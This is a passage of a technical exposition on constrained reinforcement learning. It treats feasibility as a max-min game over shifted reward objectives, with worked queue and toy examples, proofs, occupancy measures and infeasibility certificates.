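# Constrained reinforcement learning as a max-min game over several reward objectives

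## Policies, expected returns and constraints

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts and observes the results, learns to collect a high reward over time. The standard theory assumes a single reward, but many real tasks have several. For example, the software of an autonomous car has to balance safety, efficiency and comfort (an example from the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*), and no amount of comfort makes up for a crash. The usual model for such tasks is the constrained Markov decision process, a sequential decision problem with several reward functions, in which some or all of the expected returns must reach set thresholds. One approach is to turn the problem into a zero-sum game in which the agent picks a way of behaving and an imaginary opponent picks the requirement on which that behaviour does worst.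 The sign of the game's value shows whether any behaviour meets all the requirements at once.

Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, credit the formalism to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. The problem is older than the book: *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* (1989) already treats maximizing a long-run average reward under several average-cost limits. Altman's field was communication networks, where one controller has to keep delays and losses low and throughput high. His *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* describes contracts under which networks of the time guaranteed bounds on delay, loss and throughput for a whole session, as long as the sender kept to agreed traffic limits.

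His book's chapter on a single-server queue supplies the practical example in *Reinforcement Learning for Constrained and Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Gattami, Bai and Aggarwal, 2019). Customers wait in a buffer of limited size. In each time slot the controller sets the probability $a$ that the server finishes a job and the probability $b$ that a new customer arrives. The controller tries to keep delay low by keeping the queue short. Faster service costs more, and that cost is limited. Turning everyone away would eliminate delay, so a second limit applies to a cost that rises as the controller admits fewer customers.

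### The model and its policies

A finite Markov decision process consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a transition function $P(s,a,s')$, which gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. In the queue, the state is the number of customers waiting. When at least one customer is waiting and the buffer has room, the queue shortens by one with probability $a(1-b)$, grows by one with probability $(1-a)b$, and otherwise stays the same length. The problem also has $J$ reward functions $r^1,\dots,r^J$, each of which assigns a number to every state-action pair.

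A policy is a rule for choosing actions. *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (He and Cevher, 2023) starts from the most general kind, the history-dependent policy, which can use every state and action so far. A Markov policy uses only the current state and time step, and a stationary policy uses only the current state. Any of these can be deterministic, choosing one action in each situation, or randomised, assigning a probability to each action.

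A mixed policy randomises only once, before the run starts. The agent draws one policy from a probability distribution and follows it to the end, so the expected return of the mixed policy is the weighted average of the expected returns of its parts. In a typical use, *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) mixes an optimal policy for the original thresholds with an optimal policy for thresholds raised by some margin $\varphi$. If the agent draws the stricter policy with probability $\zeta$, the mixture exceeds the original thresholds by at least $\zeta\varphi$.

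To speak of returns exactly, fix a starting state or a starting distribution. The discounted return of policy $\pi$ on reward $r^j$ is

$$V_j(\pi)=\mathbf{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, r^j(s_k,a_k)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes a reward count for less the later it comes. The average return is the limit, as $T$ grows, of the expected reward per step over the first $T$ steps. Any finite opening stretch drops out of it, and it can depend on the starting state in ways that call for extra assumptions.

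Tossing a coin once to choose between two policies can give a different expected return from tossing it at every step, as a two-state example from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows. In the left state the agent can stay, for a reward of 0, or move right, for a reward of 1. In the right state it can only stay, and it earns 1 per step forever. With $\gamma=1/2$ and a start in the left state, "always stay" returns 0 and "move right at once" returns $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=2$, so choosing between them with a single fair toss returns 1 on average. A stationary policy that tosses a fair coin at every step in the left state does better, because an agent that stays gets another toss. Its expected return $V$ solves $V=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 V+\tfrac12\cdot 2$, which gives $V=4/3$. The stationary policy equivalent to the single toss instead stays with probability $2/3$ at each step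 in the left state, which gives an expected return of exactly 1.

### Meeting the constraints, or maximising under them

The term "constrained reinforcement learning" refers to two problems. In the feasibility problem, every reward function has a threshold $\theta_j$, and the task is to find a policy with $V_j(\pi)\ge\theta_j$ for all $j$, or to show that none exists. The optimisation problem adds a reward $r^0$ with no threshold, and the task is to maximise $V_0(\pi)$ over the policies that satisfy these constraints.

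Some tasks are feasibility problems from the start, with several requirements to meet and no single reward to maximise. Miryoosefi and colleagues test their method in a grid world where the agent must keep its path short, keep the probability of hitting a rock below a threshold and spread its visits almost evenly over the grid. The queue is an optimisation problem, since delay should be as low as possible, but it becomes a feasibility problem if we set a target for the delay and add it to the constraints.

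The starting distribution is part of both problems. In the two-state example, suppose a second reward function gives $-1$ for moving from left to right and otherwise matches the first, its return must be at least 0, and only the first step counts ($\gamma=0$). An agent that always starts on the left must then stay there. If it starts on the left with probability $3/4$, it must stay with probability at least $2/3$, and if it starts there with probability at most $1/2$, any policy is feasible. Whether a policy is feasible therefore depends on the starting distribution. In an ordinary decision process with one discounted reward, by contrast, a single deterministic policy is optimal from every start.

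Sources also differ in which policies they allow. The blog post allows every policy, including those that use memory and randomisation. Miryoosefi and colleagues look for a mixed policy, and Gattami and colleagues look for a stationary one. For discounted returns in a finite process, the feasibility problem has the same answer for all three classes. This follows from the properties of occupancy measures, which are the discounted shares of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair.

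### Moving a threshold to zero

In the game, every constraint must have the form "return at least zero". A reward of $(1-\gamma)\theta_j$ at every step has a discounted return of $\theta_j$, because $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$. Replacing $r^j$ by $r^j-(1-\gamma)\theta_j$ therefore lowers the return of every policy by $\theta_j$, and "at least $\theta_j$" becomes "at least zero". For average returns, the constant to subtract is $\theta_j$ itself, since the average of a constant is that constant. If a cost $c$ has an upper limit $v$, then the reward $-c$ must have a return of at least $-v$, so the new reward is $-c+(1-\gamma)v$ in the discounted case and $-c+v$ in the average case.

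Take the service cost in the queue. Suppose that running the server at probability $a$ costs $10a$ per slot, that the discounted total may not exceed 10, and that $\gamma=1/2$. Then $(1-\gamma)v=5$ and the new reward is $5-10a$. A server that always runs at $a=0.5$ costs $5+2.5+1.25+\dots=10$, exactly the limit, and its new reward is zero in every slot. (These are the figures in the simulation by Gattami and colleagues, who write the constraint directly as a cost of $10a-5$ with limit zero.)

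The limit applies only to the total, not to individual slots. A server that runs at 0.7 in the first slot earns $-2$. If it then runs at 0.3 in every later slot, it earns $2$ per slot, which adds $2(\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots)=2$ and brings the total back to zero. A constraint on the total is therefore too weak when a delay bound has to hold at every step, as in some 5G applications that Gattami and colleagues mention.

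The deduction assumes that episodes never end. If they end at different times, the agent can avoid part of the deduction by ending an episode early, unless the deduction continues after the episode ends or is applied in full at the first step.

After the shift, each reward function is an objective, and its return is the margin by which the policy satisfies or violates the corresponding constraint.

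### Zero-sum games and their value

In a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss. The smallest interesting case has two choices on each side, and Gattami and colleagues use one as a first test of their algorithm. The agent picks an action, the opponent picks an objective, and the agent receives the number in the table:

| | Objective 1 | Objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | −1 |
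| Action 2 | −1 | 1 |

If the agent commits to one action, the opponent picks the objective on which that action loses, and the agent gets −1. If the agent instead takes action 1 with probability $p$, its expected payoff is $2p-1$ on objective 1 and $1-2p$ on objective 2. The smaller of the two is $-|2p-1|$, which reaches its maximum of zero only at $p=1/2$. The agent's best strategy is therefore to choose each action with equal probability, which guarantees an expected payoff of zero.

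An opponent who picks objective 1 with probability $w$ limits the agent to at most $|2w-1|$. The lowest such limit is zero, at $w=1/2$. This matches the number from the agent's side and is called the value of the game. Without randomisation, the agent gets −1 if it has to commit first and 1 if the opponent does. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, on which Miryoosefi and colleagues build their algorithm, shows that the order of commitment doesn't affect the value once both players may randomise.

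Against an opponent who plays each action half the time, every strategy of the agent earns zero on average, even "always action 1". Only the fair coin still earns zero if the opponent changes strategy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* makes the same point with rock, paper and scissors, where every strategy does equally well against a uniformly random opponent but only uniform play is safe.

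The table also describes a decision process with one state, two objectives and both thresholds at zero. The fair coin is the only stationary policy that meets both constraints. Discounting with $\gamma=1/2$ doubles every entry, which leaves the signs unchanged. In a process with many states, each row represents a whole deterministic policy, each column represents an objective, and each entry is that policy's expected return on that objective. A lottery over rows is then a mixed policy, and a lottery over columns is a set of non-negative weights that sum to one and combine the objectives into a single reward.

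### An example with three actions

A second example from Gattami and colleagues is small enough to solve by hand and still shows most of what can happen. There is one state, there are three actions and three reward functions, and $\gamma=1/2$. Action $j$ pays $1/2$ on reward function $j$ and nothing on the other two. If a stationary policy takes action $j$ with probability $p_j$, its return there is

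$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\left(\tfrac12\right)^k\cdot\tfrac12\,p_j=p_j .$$

Each of the three returns must reach a threshold $c$. Subtracting $c/2$ from every reward shifts this threshold to zero. Action $j$ then gives a reward of $(1-c)/2$ on objective $j$ and $-c/2$ on the others, and the return on objective $j$ becomes $p_j-c$.

Before the shift, the three returns sum to one under any policy, because each step gives a reward of $1/2$ on exactly one reward function. Policies differ only in how they divide that sum. A deterministic stationary policy always repeats one action, so it returns 1 on one reward function and 0 on the other two. A deterministic policy that depends on the time step can take action 1 first, action 2 second and action 3 from then on, which gives returns of $1/2$, $1/4$ and $1/4$. No deterministic policy can achieve a higher minimum return, since the first step gives $1/2$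 to one reward function and leaves at most $1/2$ for the other two to share. Randomising evenly at each step gives an expected return of $1/3$ on all three. So does a mixed policy that draws one action evenly at the start and repeats it, although each run of that policy returns 1 on one reward function and 0 on the others. Gattami and colleagues set $c=1/3$, which requires a stationary policy to choose each action with probability $1/3$, because three probabilities that sum to one can all reach $1/3$ only if they are equal.

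## The max-min game and what the sign of its value proves

In the three-action example, a threshold of $1/3$ leaves one feasible stationary policy and any higher threshold leaves none. The max-min game generalises this into a test for any constrained decision process. From here on, $V_j(\pi)$ stands for the return of policy $\pi$ on objective $j$, after the shift that moves the threshold to zero. The agent chooses a policy, and the opponent, who knows that policy, picks the objective on which its return is lowest. The value of the game is

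$$v=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{1\le j\le J} V_j(\pi).$$

The opponent picks one objective for the whole run. Gattami and colleagues call this a Markov-Bandit game because the agent solves a Markov decision problem while the opponent solves a bandit problem, a choice among a few fixed options. In an ordinary Markov game the opponent may choose again at every step, so a negative total would no longer mean that the policy violates a constraint. Take the two-by-two table from the previous section with $\gamma=1/2$, and let the agent take action 1 at the first step and action 2 forever after. The return on objective 1 is $1-\tfrac12-\tfrac14-\dots=0$ and the return on objective 2 is $-1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=0$, so the policy meets both constraints. An opponent who could switch would still bring the total down to $-2$ by picking objective 2 for the first step and objective 1 from then on.

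### The proof

Let $m(\pi)=\min_j V_j(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ on its worst objective, so $v$ is the maximum of $m$. The claim is that a feasible policy exists if and only if $v\ge 0$.

1. A policy $\pi$ is feasible exactly when $m(\pi)\ge 0$. If every return is at least zero, so is the smallest of them. If the smallest is at least zero, so are all the others.
2. Suppose that a feasible policy $\pi'$ exists. Then $m(\pi')\ge 0$ by step 1. Since $v$ is the maximum of $m$ over all policies, $v\ge m(\pi')\ge 0$.
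3. Suppose instead that $v\ge 0$. Some policy $\pi^*$ attains the maximum, so $m(\pi^*)=v\ge 0$, and by step 1 $\pi^*$ is feasible.

Step 2 also shows that no feasible policy exists when $v<0$. Step 3 shows that whenever the problem is feasible, every policy that solves the game is feasible. An algorithm that solves the game therefore determines whether the problem is feasible and, if it is, finds a feasible policy.

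The proof works for any class of policies in which some policy attains the maximum, and it doesn't require the Markov property, randomisation or von Neumann's theorem. However, the value of the game depends on the class. In the three-action example with $c=0.3$, the problem is feasible only if the agent may randomise.

The order of play also affects the value of the game. If the opponent had to commit to a single objective first, the agent could specialise in it, and the value would be $\min_j\max_\pi V_j(\pi)$. In the three-action example this value is $1-c$, because always taking action $j$ gives a return of 1 on reward function $j$. At $c=0.4$ the value is $0.6$, yet no policy meets all three constraints. A positive value in this order shows only that the agent can meet each constraint separately. The two orders give the same value once the opponent may choose weights over the objectives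 instead of a single objective, and those weights can then prove that no feasible policy exists.

### What the proof assumes

The returns must all refer to the same starting state or starting distribution. A small example shows what can go wrong otherwise. In state A there is only one action. It pays 1 on objective 1 and $-1$ on objective 2, and leads to state C. State B also leads to C, but pays $-1$ and 1. In C the agent chooses between action $x$, which pays 2 and $-2$, and action $y$, which pays $-2$ and 2. After that all rewards are zero. Let $\gamma=1/2$, and suppose a stationary policy takes $x$ with probability $p$. From A the two returns are

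$$1+\tfrac12\bigl(2p-2(1-p)\bigr)=2p\qquad\text{and}\qquad -2p,$$

so the policy is feasible only if $p=0$. From B they are $2p-2$ and $2-2p$, and the policy is feasible only if $p=1$. The game has value zero from either state, but no stationary policy is feasible from both. If a fair coin decides between A and B, the returns average out to $2p-1$ and $1-2p$, and $p=1/2$ is feasible for that starting distribution.

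A designer who wants one stationary policy to be feasible from every state can let the opponent choose the starting state along with the objective. The same proof works, with one column for each state-objective pair. In this example, the larger game has value $-1$, which the agent gets at $p=1/2$.

The number of constraints is finite here, so a worst objective exists. With infinitely many constraints, the greatest lower bound of the returns can replace their minimum, and the equivalence still holds as long as some policy attains the outer maximum. However, a policy may then satisfy each constraint by a positive margin while the greatest lower bound is zero. Miryoosefi and colleagues use infinitely many constraints in their grid world, where they require the vector of visiting probabilities to lie within a Euclidean distance of 0.12 from an even spread over part of the grid. Points within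 a fixed distance of a centre form a ball, which takes infinitely many linear constraints to describe.

The remaining premise is that some policy attains the maximum. For discounted returns in a finite process this always holds. A stationary policy is a table of probabilities, one row per state, with non-negative entries and rows that sum to one. The set of such tables is closed and bounded, hence compact. The return of a policy is

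$$V_j(\pi)=\beta^{\top}(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}r^j_\pi,$$

where $\beta$ is the starting distribution, $P_\pi$ the matrix of transition probabilities under $\pi$, and $r^j_\pi$ the vector of expected one-step rewards in each state. The inverse exists for every policy because $\gamma<1$, and its entries vary continuously with the policy. So each $V_j$ is continuous, the minimum of finitely many continuous functions is continuous, and a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum.

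Without this premise, $v$ is only the least upper bound of the worst returns. If $v>0$, some policy still has a worst return above zero and is feasible. If $v<0$, no policy is feasible. If $v=0$, the proof fails because there may be no feasible policy. In the two-by-two table, for example, suppose the agent can use any probability $p$ except that of the fair coin. With $\gamma=1/2$, the worst return is $-2|2p-1|$, which can be arbitrarily close to zero, but every remaining policy violates a constraint. With long-run average rewards, $v$ can be zero with no feasible policy even when no options are artificially removed.

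### The theorem as published

In their preprint, Gattami and colleagues state the equivalence for discounted returns in Theorem 3 and for average returns in Theorem 5. Each statement contains a different slip.

Theorem 3 assumes that the constrained problem is feasible and concludes that the policy that solves the game is feasible if and only if $v\ge 0$. But under that assumption $v\ge 0$ always holds, by step 2 above, and the policy is always feasible, so the condition is redundant. Their proof never uses the assumption. It shows that a non-negative value yields a feasible policy and that no feasible policy exists if the value is negative, so deleting the assumption gives the theorem they prove. They also need this stronger version for their queue simulation. At the most demanding target, all three returns settle below zero, and they conclude that no feasible policy exists. Theorem 3 as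 stated can't support that conclusion because it assumes feasibility.

Theorem 5 correctly omits the supposition but states the condition as $v>0$. The paper's own two-by-two example is a counterexample. With one state, the fair coin has an average return of zero on both objectives, so it meets both constraints and solves the game, but $v=0$. The strict inequality is probably a misprint, since the proof refers back to the argument for Theorem 3, which yields $v\ge 0$.

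Combining the hypotheses of Theorem 5 with the inequality of Theorem 3 gives the correct statement for both kinds of return, if some policy attains the maximum. These remarks concern the preprint's wording. The conference paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gattami, Bai and Aggarwal, 2021), uses the same game for discounted and average rewards.

### Slack and shortfall

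In the three-action example, the margins $p_1-c$, $p_2-c$ and $p_3-c$ add up to $1-3c$ under every policy. The smallest margin can't exceed their average, so no policy can make it larger than $1/3-c$. Choosing each action with probability $1/3$ reaches this bound, so the value is $v=1/3-c$.

| Threshold $c$ | Game value $v$ | Feasible stationary policies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1/30 | all with $p_1,p_2,p_3\ge 0.3$ |
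| 1/3 | 0 | only $(1/3,1/3,1/3)$ |
| 0.4 | −1/15 | none |

A positive value is the slack of the problem, the margin by which the agent can meet all constraints at once. If the value $v$ is negative, $-v$ is the smallest amount by which a designer can lower every threshold equally to make the problem feasible. Lowering every threshold by $d$ raises every return $V_j(\pi)$ by $d$ for every policy, so the value rises to $v+d$. By the theorem, the relaxed problem is feasible exactly when $v+d\ge 0$. At $c=0.4$, the smallest such reduction is $1/15$, which brings the thresholds down to $1/3$.

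Instead of lowering all three thresholds equally, the designer could lower only one. At $c=0.4$ the thresholds add up to 1.2 and the returns add up to 1, so leaving two thresholds at 0.4 and lowering the third to 0.2 would also make the constraints feasible. The designer can't tell from the value of the game which constraint matters least.

For discounted returns, $v$ is a total over the whole run, and multiplying it by $1-\gamma$ converts it into a constant amount per step. With $\gamma=1/2$, a slack of $1/30$ is $1/60$ per step. With $\gamma=0.99$, a slack of 1 is only 0.01 per step. Slacks from problems with different discount factors are therefore comparable only after this conversion.

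Miryoosefi and colleagues instead measure infeasibility by the Euclidean distance from a policy's vector of returns to the target set, which contains the return vectors that satisfy the constraints. They look for the mixed policy that minimizes this distance. When the constraints have the form "return at least zero", the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared shortfalls. At $c=0.4$ the even split is again the best choice, with three shortfalls of $1/15$ and a distance of $\sqrt3/15\approx0.115$. In general, when $v<0$ the smallest distance lies between $-v$ and $\sqrt J\,(-v)$, because the length of a vector of $J$ shortfalls is between its largest entry and $\sqrt J$ times that entry.

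The two measures can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy has returns $(-1,-1)$ and another has returns $(0,-1.2)$. The first is better under the max-min rule, because its largest shortfall is 1 rather than 1.2. The second is better under the Euclidean rule, because its distance is 1.2 rather than about 1.41.

Distance also can't fall below zero, so it is the same for a problem with plenty of slack and for one with none. This is because Miryoosefi and colleagues write the distance as a game in which the opponent picks a vector of length at most one, which can be the zero vector. If a policy satisfies every constraint with slack, the opponent can pick zero, making the payoff zero. In the max-min game the opponent has to pick an objective, so the value can be positive.

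### Rescaling an objective

Constraints often come in different units. In one experiment, Miryoosefi and colleagues limit the discounted probability of hitting a rock to 0.2 and require a reward of at least $-0.17$. The max-min game treats a margin of 0.01 on the probability as equal to a margin of 0.01 on the reward, although the two have little in common, so its results may depend on the choice of units.

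The answer to the feasibility question doesn't depend on it at all. Multiplying objective $j$ by a positive number $a_j$ leaves the sign of its return unchanged for every policy. The same policies remain feasible, and $v$ keeps its sign. (The multiplication has to come after the shift to zero, or else apply to the threshold too. Multiplying the reward alone would change the constraint.)

The size of $v$ and the policy that solves the game (the maximin policy) do change. If $c=0.3$ and objective 1 is multiplied by 10, the agent maximises the smallest of $10(p_1-0.3)$, $p_2-0.3$ and $p_3-0.3$. At the optimum all three equal some number $t$, since otherwise the agent could raise the minimum by shifting probability towards the worst objective. This gives $p_1=0.3+t/10$ and $p_2=p_3=0.3+t$. The probabilities sum to one, so $0.9+2.1t=1$ and $t=1/21$. The maximin policy moves from $(1/3,1/3,1/3)$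 to about $(0.305, 0.348, 0.348)$, and the value increases from $1/30$ to $1/21$.

When the problem is feasible, the factor of ten lowers the priority of objective 1, shrinking its margin in the original units from 0.033 to 0.005. The opponent compares scaled margins, so a small original margin is enough for objective 1, and the agent puts more probability on the other two. If the problem is infeasible, the effect reverses. At $c=0.4$ the same calculation gives $1.2+2.1t=1$, so $t=-2/21$, and the policy is about $(0.390, 0.305, 0.305)$. Objective 1 now falls short by less than 0.01 and the other two by about 0.095. In both cases the margin of objective 1 in the original units is $t/10$, so its surplus or shortfall is a tenth of that of the other objectives.

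The scale factors are therefore a design decision. A sensible choice is to divide each objective by the smallest difference that matters to the designer. The value $v$ is then the smallest margin on any constraint, measured in those differences, and a negative $v$ is a shortfall. In that case, lowering each threshold $j$ by $-v/a_j$ restores feasibility.

### Approximate solutions

Algorithms rarely solve the game exactly. Call a policy $\hat\pi$ $\varepsilon$-optimal if its worst return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible:

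$$\min_j V_j(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ v-\varepsilon.$$

If $v\ge 0$, the right-hand side is at least $-\varepsilon$, so $\hat\pi$ violates no constraint by more than $\varepsilon$. If $v\ge\varepsilon$, the slack is large enough to offset the error in the solution, so the right-hand side is at least zero and $\hat\pi$ violates no constraint.

In the three-action example with $c=0.3$, the slack is about 0.033, so any solution with an error of at most 0.03 is feasible. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the policy $(0.400, 0.315, 0.285)$ is $\varepsilon$-optimal, because its worst return of $-0.015$ is above $v-\varepsilon\approx-0.017$, but it violates the third constraint. At $c=1/3$ there is no slack, and every stationary policy other than the even split violates at least one constraint, however small its error.

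The inequality also bounds $v$ for someone who knows $\varepsilon$ and the policy's exact returns. Let $x$ be the worst return of $\hat\pi$. Then $v$ lies between $x$ and $x+\varepsilon$. If $x\ge 0$, the policy is feasible. If $x<-\varepsilon$, then $v<0$ and no feasible policy exists. If $-\varepsilon\le x<0$, the result is inconclusive, and only a more accurate solution can settle the question. If the returns are estimated from samples, the inconclusive range is wider.

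*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2022) points out that existing algorithms often return an "$\varepsilon$-feasible" policy, which may violate the constraints slightly. Work on how much data an agent needs separates relaxed feasibility, which tolerates small violations, from strict feasibility, which tolerates none. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) uses this distinction for average returns. In such work, slack appears as the Slater constant and affects the amount of data needed only in the strict case.

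### Maximin, Pareto-optimal and reward-maximising policies

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. This is a common standard for problems with several rewards, but it doesn't guarantee feasibility. In the three-action example, every policy is Pareto-optimal because the returns always add up to the same total, so a gain on one objective means a loss on another. The policy "always action 1" is therefore Pareto-optimal, but with $c=0.3$ it violates two of the three constraints.

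A maximin policy may not be Pareto-optimal. Suppose the agent can choose only among a policy with returns $(1,1)$, a policy with returns $(1,5)$, and mixtures of the two. Every choice has a worst return of 1, so every choice solves the game, including the first policy, which the second dominates. The opponent never picks objective 2 when its return is above 1, so improving that return further does not raise the max-min score.

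No policy beats a maximin policy on every objective, since it would then have a higher worst return. An easy way to get a Pareto-optimal policy is to choose, among all maximin policies, one with the largest sum of returns. Any policy that improved on it in some objective without doing worse in another would also be maximin and would have a larger sum, which is impossible.

The game differs more from constrained maximisation. Suppose that the three-action example also has a primary reward $r^0$ that pays $1/2$ for action 1, so that its return is $p_1$. With $c=0.3$, the best feasible policy for this reward is $(0.4, 0.3, 0.3)$, which returns 0.4. The maximin policy returns only $1/3$, because the game does not include $r^0$. However, the policy that returns 0.4 has no margin on objectives 2 and 3, so any drop in $p_2$ or $p_3$ violates a constraint. The maximin policy leaves a margin of $1/30$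 on all three objectives.

A designer can choose a point in between by raising the thresholds before maximising. With all three thresholds at 0.32, the best policy for the primary reward is $(0.36, 0.32, 0.32)$. Its primary return is 0.04 lower, but it satisfies the original constraints by a margin of at least 0.02. Raising all thresholds equally lowers every policy's worst return by the same amount, so the max-min game ranks the policies as before. In the maximisation problem, it moves the solution towards the maximin policy, which the solution reaches at a threshold of $1/3$.

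## Randomised policies and weights that prove no policy exists

A negative game value means that no policy is feasible. Trying policies one at a time cannot establish this, because the value is a maximum over infinitely many policies. Weights on the objectives prove infeasibility if even the best policy for the weighted sum has a negative return, since every policy must then violate at least one constraint. Checking this requires solving only one ordinary decision process with a single reward. For discounted returns in a finite process, such weights exist whenever the problem is infeasible, as long as the agent may randomise. The proof uses occupancy measures, which turn the choice of a policy into a linear problem.

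### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ gives the discounted share of time that the policy spends on each state-action pair:

$$x_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_k=s,\ a_k=a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one. If a run ended after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, $x_\pi(s,a)$ would be the probability that $(s,a)$ is its last pair.

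Multiplying each share by the reward for that pair and adding up gives the return, apart from the same factor:

$$(1-\gamma)\,V_j(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}x_\pi(s,a)\,r^j(s,a).$$

The return is therefore linear in the occupancy measure, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same return on every objective, whatever the rewards are.

Occupancy measures also obey one linear equation per state, called a flow equation:

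$$\sum_a x(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\beta(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}x(s',a')\,P(s',a',s).$$

The left-hand side is the share of time the agent spends in state $s$. The agent either starts in $s$, with probability $\beta(s)$, or arrives from the previous step's state-action pair, whose contribution is discounted by a factor of $\gamma$. The equations also hold for policies with memory, because the next state depends only on the current state and action.

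The two-state example from the first section shows the numbers, with $\gamma=1/2$ and a start on the left:

| Policy | Left, stay | Left, move | Right, stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Move at once | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One fair toss between them | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The last row is the average of the other two. Its share of time on the left is $3/4$, which agrees with the flow equation: $\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac34$.

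### Why stationary policies are enough

Take any non-negative numbers $x(s,a)$ that satisfy the flow equations, and write $x(s)$ for the sum of $x(s,a)$ over all actions. Define a stationary policy by

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{x(s,a)}{x(s)},$$

with arbitrary probabilities in states where $x(s)=0$. In the last row of the table this gives a probability of staying on the left of $\tfrac12\big/\tfrac34=\tfrac23$, the figure that the first section stated without proof.

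The occupancy measure of this policy is exactly $x$. Since $x(s,a)=x(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$, the flow equations become

$$x^{\top}=(1-\gamma)\beta^{\top}+\gamma\,x^{\top}P_\pi,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x^{\top}=(1-\gamma)\beta^{\top}(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1},$$

where $x$ is now the vector of state shares. Because the inverse exists, the equations have only one solution. The policy's own state shares solve them as well and must therefore equal $x(s)$. Multiplying by $\pi(a\mid s)$ extends the match to state-action pairs.

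*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses this argument to show that some stationary policy reproduces the occupancy measure of any given policy, including policies that depend on history. The argument works for any solution of the flow equations, so it also shows that these equations and non-negativity describe exactly the achievable occupancy measures. These measures form a polytope, a bounded region with flat faces. At each corner the policy uses one action in every state it visits, so each corner belongs to a deterministic stationary policy. Every other point is a weighted average of corners, which the agent can realise by drawing one of the corner policies at the start. History-dependent, stationary and mixed policies therefore achieve the same return vectors, so feasibility doesn't depend on which of these classes the agent uses.

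### Averages of returns and averages of action probabilities

Returns are linear in the occupancy measure, so the set of achievable return vectors is also a polytope. It is therefore convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two return vectors in it.

Averaging the action probabilities of two policies is a different operation. Suppose that in state A the agent goes left, which ends the run, or right, which leads to state B. In B, left ends the run and right causes a crash with a reward of $-1$. If the agent goes right with probability $p$ in A and $q$ in B, its return on this objective is $-\gamma pq$. The policies "right in A, left in B" and "left in A, right in B" never crash, so both have a return of zero. Averaging their action probabilities gives $p=q=1/2$, and the agent then crashes in a quarter of runs, for a return of $-\gamma/4$. A concave function that is zero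 at both ends would be at least zero at the midpoint, so the return is not concave in the action probabilities.

Averaging the two occupancy measures instead gives $p=1/2$ and $q=0$. The second policy never reaches B, so its choice there has no weight in the average, and the resulting policy never crashes.

### The game as a linear program

A linear program maximises a linear quantity under linear equations and inequalities. In terms of occupancy measures, the max-min game becomes

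$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximise}\quad & t\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r^j(s,a)\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,t\quad\text{for } j=1,\dots,J,\\ & x\ge 0\ \text{ and the flow equations.}\end{aligned}$$

For a fixed $x$, the largest permitted $t$ is the return on the worst objective, so the maximum of $t$ over all $x$ is the game value $v$. Dividing the optimal $x(s,a)$ by $x(s)$ gives a stationary policy that solves the game. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the program has $SA+1$ unknowns, $S$ equations and $J$ inequalities besides $x\ge 0$.

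The feasibility problem is easy for a finite process with known transition probabilities, because standard algorithms solve linear programs with rational data in time polynomial in the length of the input. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* adds the assumption that the problem is well-conditioned, meaning that tiny changes to the numbers don't change the answer. The assumption is unnecessary with exact arithmetic, but a solver that rounds its numbers can get the sign of $v$ wrong when $v$ is close to zero.

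The program also limits how much the agent needs to randomise. At a corner of its feasible region, at most $S+J-1$ of the numbers $x(s,a)$ are positive. Some solution of the game therefore uses at most $J-1$ actions beyond the one per state that a deterministic policy uses. A process with 100 states and three objectives has a solution that randomises in at most two states. The three-action example reaches the limit, because its only state needs two extra actions. For maximising one reward under $M$ constraints, *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves a similar bound of $M$ extra actions, even when the state space is countably infinite.

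### From a single objective to weights

Weights are non-negative numbers $w_1,\dots,w_J$ that sum to one. A weighted average of returns can't be lower than the smallest return, and it equals the smallest when all the weight is on the worst objective. The opponent thus gains nothing from weights when it moves second, and

$$v=\max_{\pi}\min_{w}\sum_j w_jV_j(\pi).$$

The payoff is linear in the occupancy measure for fixed weights and linear in the weights for a fixed occupancy measure. Both players choose from a convex, closed and bounded set. These are the conditions of the minimax theorem, so the order of play no longer matters:

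$$v=\min_{w}\max_{\pi}\sum_j w_jV_j(\pi).$$

The inner maximisation now solves an ordinary decision process with the single reward $r_w=\sum_j w_jr^j$. A policy that attains the maximum is a best response to the weights, and at least one best response is deterministic and stationary.

### Infeasibility certificates

The second formula for $v$ leads to a strict alternative. Exactly one of these statements is true:

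- Some policy has $V_j(\pi)\ge 0$ on every objective.
- Some weights give every policy a negative combined return, $\sum_j w_jV_j(\pi)<0$.

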